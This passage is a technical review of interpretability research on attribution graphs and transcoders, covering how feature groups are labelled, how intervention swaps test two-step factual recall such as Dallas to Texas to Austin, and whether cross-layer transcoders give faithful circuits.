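2. The language model writes about five probes, which are sentences with a similar structure to the prompt. One is "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and another is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
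3. The software records each feature's activation at every token of every probe.
4. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name.
5. Features with the same role and name become a supernode.

A feature's activations on a single prompt can suggest the wrong label. Feature 74108 in layer 20 is most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it might just detect that word. In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and most active on a "the" just before "capital". The method therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

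The software applies the rules in this order and stops at the first that fits:

| Rule | Name |
|---|---|
| The feature peaks on one particular token in at least 80% of the probes | That token, such as "Texas" |
| It is in layer 7 or later and peaks on function words such as "is", at least twice as strongly as on content words | "Say" plus a content word within seven tokens |
| Its average activation in a typical probe is more than 55% of its peak | A content word plus "related" |
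| It is in layers 0 to 3, or mostly peaks on content words | The content word with the highest activation |

These rules use only the places where a feature is active, not the tokens it promotes. A feature that was active just before "Austin" but lowered that token's logit could still get the name "Say (Austin)".

On the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The human-annotated graph has 21 features and scores of 0.70 and 0.30. This difference is weak evidence of the quality of the groups, because Neuronpedia counts ungrouped features as error and the automatic version includes over 20 times as many features. The human graph also appears to be the one from the Dallas case study, which uses PLTs, so the two graphs may share no features.

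An earlier version of the method was tested for coherence on a graph about Michael Jordan. In the rule-based groups, 42.5% of activation peaks fell on the group's most common token, compared with 18.3% in groups based on similar activations and 30.1% in groups based on layer and influence. This measure favours the rule-based groups, however, because the rules use peak tokens. On the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated groups are, the rule-based groups scored 0.12 and the groups based on layer and influence scored 0.71.

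The comparison of the Dallas and Oakland graphs also comes from the earlier version, and it covers only that one pair of cities. Of 39 Dallas features, 25 carried over to the Oakland graph. Those 25 were in layer 6 on average, while the rest were in layer 16 on average.

### Testing the groups with thousands of swaps

The later version has much stronger evidence, from 44,596 interventions. Birardi and Paulo used four kinds of two-step question, about state capitals, who wrote the book with a given character, who founded the company that makes a given product, and painters' first names. For each pair of items, they suppressed the groups for one and boosted the corresponding groups for the other, while letting attention patterns change. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the second item's answer.

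They compared the groups with two controls. One used random features, with the same number in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence.

| Questions | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
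| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups had more chances to succeed than the random control, because their figures count the best of seven combinations of groups, while the control's count the best of three sets. Both also include a search for a better strength. With all the groups at the default strength, only about 31% of the state swaps worked. The advantage over the controls is still too large to be explained by extra attempts, except perhaps for paintings.

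In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. Suppression of the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, and studies that only suppress a group need a random-feature control.

Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic feature groups with human ones only for swaps towards Texas. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human groups for 38. The human groups contain far fewer features, so most of the extra features in the automatic groups added little in this test. The automatic method saves time, since one graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU.

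### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to use information missing from example texts. Researchers usually label a neuron from the words around the token where it is most active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

ADAG instead gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt:

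input_i = x_i · ∂a/∂x_i

output_j = a · ∂z_j/∂a

Here, a is the neuron's activation, x_i is the embedding of input token i, and z_j is the logit of candidate answer j. The first list shows which tokens in the prompt activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers' logits it raised or lowered.

To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, A, and of their output lists, C. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

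similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (A = 0.9) but have different effects on the answers (C = 0.1). Their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups and used 64 for the state capitals.

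This formula separates neurons with opposite effects. With 64 groups, 0.0% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the candidate answers, compared with 10% to 23% for three standard clustering methods.

Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs. For each description, another model predicts the numbers in the profile from the description alone, and the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers is the description's score. On the hand-made groups in the Texas circuit, the best model-written descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's. The model's score was the best of 20 attempts, which probably accounts for some of its advantage on outputs. For the inputs to the "say Austin" group, the model scored much lower than the expert, 0.44 against 0.67.

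The researchers then ran the whole process on the state capitals and set one group at a time to zero on the Texas question. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

| Group set to zero | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

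Setting neurons to zero is a milder test than multiplying them by negative numbers, as the earlier Llama study did, and the first result matches that study's main finding. "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a state next to Texas.

ADAG doesn't show how much of the answer comes through Texas, though, because it put neurons for the city and the state into one group. Setting that group to zero weakens both the two-step route and the shortcut. Those neurons may have similar causes and effects, but studying two-step recall requires distinguishing the city neurons from the state neurons.

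### Asking a language model to do the grouping

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried the simplest approach in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe each of Gemma 2 2B's PLT features from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then grouped the 50 most influential features by description, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or removed groups that seemed redundant or irrelevant. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

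The researchers compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs from circuit-tracer. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
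| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini because the model formed its groups from descriptions like those in the test. A person may have grouped two features because they play the same role in the graph, even if their descriptions differ. The text test is closer to the original evidence, and the human and automatic groups are about equal on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% against 70.9%.

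Patel and colleagues also traced 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate fact and half with another country. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate fact in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, the researchers found relevant features that it had missed, and in the third there were none.

GPT-5 mini's input included the question and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, so it could guess which state or country to look for. The interventions are a useful check on this. Setting the group for the intermediate fact to zero generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability. These changes are much milder than those in the original Dallas swap.

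The method ignores the edges between features and each feature's layer and position. Its labels can identify a group of features for Texas but can't show that Texas comes between Dallas and Austin. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

### Whether labels match what features do

Friedman and Song prefer rules to model-written descriptions, and their software uses the rules from probe prompting. They cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that model-written descriptions can fail to predict the effects of interventions. A description based on example texts explains when a feature is active, but the feature may affect the output in a way the description doesn't capture.

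Rules can also produce a plausible label for the wrong concept. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Windows with Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, they boosted a group that their rules had labelled "company". This should have led to the name of the founder, Palmer Luckey, but Gemma gave the most probability to "Rift", the name of the headset. The researchers conclude that the group represents the product rather than the company.

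The rules are reproducible once the probes are fixed, but a language model chooses the concepts and writes the probes. A concept it leaves out can't easily become a group. For example, ADAG's group for "not southern capitals" would be hard to find with probes about Dallas, Texas and Austin. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their thresholds on early examples and didn't test how much small changes to them would alter the groups. When they used English probes and function words on the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the groups made no sense until they added French probes and function words.

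So the interventions don't show that either kind of label is more faithful. They mainly test which features belong together, and a group can pass even if its name is slightly wrong. A fair comparison would apply all three methods to the same Gemma graphs, then run the same swaps on equal numbers of features. Birardi and Paulo's published test works on groups from any source.

### Patterns across many graphs

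Gemma rarely seems to fail Patel and colleagues' 100 questions because it lacks the intermediate fact. Features for that fact appeared in 99 graphs, including nearly all those for wrong answers. On questions that Gemma got wrong, doubling these features still tended to make the right answer more likely. This suggests that the signal is weak or that the step from the state or country to its capital goes wrong, although features can be present without carrying enough information.

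The swaps show which features are most useful for changing an answer. The table gives success rates for the main combinations at the default strength. For state capitals, the input is the city, the intermediate fact is the state and the answer is the capital.

| Groups changed | States | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Intermediate fact | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
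| Answer | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate fact and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |

In every domain except paintings, changing the intermediate fact and the answer together worked best, and changing the input as well made the result worse. Birardi and Paulo think this is because the input features represent what the model reads rather than what it should produce. The default strength, 20 times a feature's normal level, may also be too high when so many features change at once. The successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9.

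They also report that the intermediate fact has the strongest effect on its own, averaging 28.5% across the four domains, compared with 24.7% for the answer. But their figures for each domain, shown above, average 24.4% and 13.3%. The intermediate fact still ranks higher, but this depends heavily on the results for books. For products and paintings, the answer features worked better.

Whether a state swap worked depended more on the new state than on the original one. Swaps worked from most starting states, but Gemma hardly ever switched to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. When Kansas was swapped for New Hampshire, it answered "Oklahoma City" instead of "Concord". Birardi and Paulo suggest that Gemma gives these capitals a low probability even without intervention. The original swap from Texas to California was therefore probably one of the easier cases.

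## How far the graphs can be trusted

The swaps show that certain features can change an answer, but not that a graph has the right steps between the prompt and the answer. An attribution graph describes a replacement model, and two replacement models can copy the same MLPs in different ways. Nobody knows the true circuit for a fact in Gemma or Haiku, so researchers can't check a graph against it. But they can trace one prompt through different replacements of the same model and compare the graphs.

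### The same prompt through a CLT and PLTs

Ameisen and colleagues published pairs of such graphs for their 18-layer model. The CLT and the PLTs had 10 million features each.

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| A second prompt | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| The same second prompt | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

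On the second prompt, the completeness scores are almost equal but the replacement scores differ widely. Path length probably explains much of the difference. If every step takes 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a path of two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 41%. A CLT that wrongly left out a real step would have shorter paths, so it would tend to get a higher replacement score.

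In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoder designs on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. They trained each design on 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores on 260 prompts. The designs had roughly the same number of parameters, so the PLTs had four times as many features per layer as the CLTs. The CLTs generally scored higher, but the researchers describe the PLTs as not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

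The gap in the table is wide partly because Ameisen and colleagues gave both types the same number of features, which made the CLT a much larger network. With equal training compute, they found that CLTs were better on some measures and comparable on others.

### Why a closer copy may not give a better graph

A skip connection is a cheap way to make a transcoder more accurate. It adds a linear map from the MLP's input straight to the transcoder's output:

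ŷ = W_dec f + W_skip x + b_dec

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reported that skip transcoders offered a better trade-off between interpretability and accuracy than sparse autoencoders. In the GPT-2 tests, PLTs with skip connections had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs with the same number of active features, but their replacement scores were mostly lower, except when very few features were active.

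Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers. Its input x includes whatever the earlier transcoders failed to explain, and W_skip carries this forward. All of W_skip x can help reduce reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features and tokens counts toward the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, but less than switching to a CLT did.

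The researchers also fine-tuned a GPT-2 skip transcoder to make the whole replacement model's output match the original's more closely. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The drop in replacement score is small, and a different balance between the training goals might have avoided it. Still, a replacement model that predicts the next token more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a graph that explains more.

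*CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduced an open-source library for training CLTs, notes that the library still minimises reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score.

### How a CLT can skip a real step

A more serious objection is that CLT training rewards the wrong circuits. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a tiny model whose circuit they had built by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it calculates

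(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model has two MLP layers. The first checks the two XORs with four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
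|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 (true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (false) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (false) |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values to both layers at once. Four more handled the false cases. The CLT thus replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. PLTs trained on the same data kept the second step, and their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

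The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, so one feature that writes to four layers is penalized less than four features that write to one layer each. If the number of active features is fixed instead, the extra decoder vectors are not penalized. Ameisen and colleagues used the joint-length penalty for their CLTs, so the objection applies directly to the Haiku graphs.

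### What this means for Dallas and Texas

On the Dallas prompt, the skipped step could be Texas. A CLT feature writes only at its own token position, so attention still has to carry something from "Dallas" to the last position. But a single early Dallas feature could write information about Texas into the outputs of many later layers, leaving little need for separate Texas features. If attention then carried that information to the last position, where it activated "say Austin", the graph would show an edge from Dallas straight to "say Austin". This would look like a shortcut even if the model had worked out the state first.

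PLTs can have this problem too, because a Dallas feature can write information about Texas into the output of its own layer. However, a PLT needs additional features to reproduce the Texas information that later MLPs add.

The Texas step in Haiku is therefore better supported than the shortcut. The CLT learned Texas features even though its training favored leaving them out, and the swaps confirmed that these features affect the answer. Llama also has a group of Texas neurons. The evidence for the shortcut is an edge in a CLT graph, and this objection undermines that type of evidence.

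Gemma offers an easy test because Neuronpedia can trace the same prompt with PLTs or a CLT. If the direct path from Dallas to Austin carried a much larger share of the influence in the CLT graph than in the PLT graph, some of that share would probably come from the CLT rather than from Gemma.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of skipped steps in two real models. In GPT-2 Small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared the fellows' CLT with the Gemma Scope PLTs on 60 prompts, although a figure caption gives 45. Nearly all the contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs, whereas every layer contributed a similar amount in the PLT graphs.

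The theory predicts these patterns, but they would also appear if the CLTs worked as intended, because merging repeated features into one early feature moves influence towards the early layers without omitting a real step in the computation.

The researchers' case study uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma can recite. Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph has features that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs in general. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, where the prediction looked like pure memorisation.

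The intervention shows that the verb features affect Gemma's answer, so the CLT graph seems to be missing something. Lange and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which graph is right overall, since Gemma might really use a lookup table here.

PLTs are also an unreliable standard for comparison. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a single-layer transcoder to copy a function that takes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the function treats it like any other. A real transcoder could do the same with repeated text, such as a common licence or a fact that websites state in the same words. The graph would then make the model's answer look more memorised than it is.

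Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original function responds to small changes in its input. He describes the work as very preliminary, and it doesn't show how well the method would work on a language model.

### Replies to the objection

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Lange and colleagues' work argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The commenter suggested giving the toy model values other than 1 and −1 and checking whether the CLT failed where the PLTs didn't. Lange liked the test but replied that two models can give the same answers to every input and still calculate them differently. The commenter's standard is probably more useful for factual recall, because someone who traces the Dallas prompt usually wants to know whether the model would also answer correctly for a less familiar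 city.

Another commenter thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the training penalty makes such gaps systematic and that the team was working on more cases.

The researchers' preferred fix is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that a feature that writes to four layers is penalised as much as four features. They hadn't tried it. A third commenter had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed to train CLTs.

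### What interventions can and can't settle

Interventions avoid part of the problem because they run on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with how much the second changes when the first is switched off. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The effects diverged considerably over further layers, especially in size. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long path from an early feature to the answer.

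The open CLTs are hard to check one feature at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most features in the CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had no effect when switched off individually. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since other features can make up for the missing one. Researchers therefore have to change groups of features together, which tests the broad outline of a circuit but not its individual edges.

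### Why attention fetched the fact

Since CLT and PLT graphs normally hold attention patterns fixed, neither shows why the model attended to "Dallas". This gap may be minor for a short prompt with only one place name, but in other cases the graph leaves out the recall itself.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answers "B". The graph traces this answer mainly to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step affects the answer by directing attention to option B.

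Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, and a higher score means more attention. The score depends on the residual stream vectors at the two positions, r_q where the head is collecting information and r_k where it might collect it from. If each vector is a sum of features with activations a and directions v, the score is

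r_qᵀ W_QK r_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

where W_QK is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. For the multiple-choice question, the scores depended heavily on "correct answer" features at option B. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's choice.

Another problem was identifying which heads carried each edge. Information can pass through a different head in every layer, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the distance between two features. Using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer solved this, because each edge then crosses only one layer. But effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the explanation may apply only to the exact prompt.

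On the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the researchers found that a limited set of attention heads in Haiku converted the concept of "small" to "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features only in the attention calculation, "grand" became much less likely and Haiku began to predict French synonyms for "small".

Another result suggests that checking a fact can work differently from recalling it. When Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded when the object and the colour matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first recalled the colour and then compared it with the question.

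The method breaks down each position's score but doesn't automatically show why one position scored higher than another. For the question about the war, error nodes hid how Haiku computed that 1945 was correct.

### The Dallas prompt with attention included

For open models, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Its replacement for attention is called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), Lorsa has far more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at each token, and each writes in a single direction. A Lorsa head can therefore serve as a node in a graph, much like a transcoder feature. OpenMOSS calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model.

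Neuronpedia offers these graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, and Lin and colleagues introduced them with the Dallas prompt. Triangles in the graphs are attention nodes, and circles are transcoder features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. On the Dallas prompt, a user could look for the node that carries information about Texas to the last word and check whether "capital" features helped direct it there. Lin and colleagues don't describe what the attention nodes do in this graph or report any interventions, so the graph isn't yet evidence about how Qwen recalls the answer.

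Replacing attention also creates a second copy that may be unfaithful to the original. The Lorsa paper reports that its heads don't simply reproduce the original attention patterns, so what causes Lorsa to attend to "Dallas" may differ from what causes Qwen to. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters never become active, although better starting values greatly reduced the problem. Kamath and colleagues tried their own attention replacement but chose autoencoders because errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

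Fixed attention patterns limited Anthropic's original Haiku graphs as much as they limit the open ones. Anthropic has since traced attention in Haiku, but the published graphs of facts in Gemma and Llama do not include it.

### When error nodes hide the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues write that error nodes are often so prevalent that researchers can't trace the important circuits. Any path traced back to an error node stops there. If the largest contribution to a Texas feature came from an error node, researchers couldn't tell whether that contribution ultimately depended on "Dallas", on "state" or on something else.

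Haiku's graphs have this problem too. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data. They handle a plain English sentence about a capital city better, but the Eiffel Tower study found that they do poorly on an edited model.

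Reconstruction error can be higher for a larger model. The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's CLT, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5%. A larger model probably has more concepts for the transcoder to learn.

The graphs' reliability also depends on how well the transcoders fit, and the open ones vary widely, as the replacement scores for Gemma and Qwen in the study of year features showed. Training better transcoders for small models takes relatively little compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features and three times as much training data would take about 3,800 hours.

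### Lookup tables instead of geometry

Transcoders can also break up a structure that the original model represents as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by combining angles. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Transcoders are trained to preserve information and keep few features active, but not to preserve the distances and angles between concepts.

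Haiku's graphs have the same lookup-table features, so the problem isn't specific to small models. It may get worse with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the CLT grew.

Most facts in the case studies, such as Jordan's sport, have no obvious geometry for a graph to lose. Years are the most likely exception. Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Lindsey and colleagues report that one feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. The graph differed somewhat from an earlier study's account of the same task, and the researchers thought sparse training probably caused such narrow features. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple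 mechanism* concludes that sparse models may represent and break down a computation in their own way.

The year features in Gemma could have the same origin. If Gemma arranges years along a curve, a transcoder might divide the curve into pieces that each cover a year or two. The features would still carry information about dates, but the division into separate years would come from the transcoder.

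### From one prompt to stored knowledge

A graph of one prompt can't show how a model stores facts in general, but the transcoder used to build it might, since the connection between two features also has a weight that is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used these weights to study addition in Haiku, but found most of them hard to interpret. Many connect features that are never active together, and the basic version of the weights leaves out connections through attention.

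The alternative is to trace many prompts and look for what they share. This evidence is broader for the open models than for Claude, because anyone can trace more prompts on them. Researchers have tested dozens of state capitals in Llama and Gemma, while Anthropic's main evidence on this kind of question comes from one prompt about Dallas and a few swaps.

Most of these questions follow one template, so the features they share may represent the template as much as the facts. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether a model stores a fact in one place or in several layers at once. Researchers could approach this by tracing the link between Texas and Austin in differently worded prompts, including some that start from Austin and ask for the state. Features that recurred in all of them would be candidates for the stored fact. If they do store it, switching them off should impair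 the model's answers to every version of the question.
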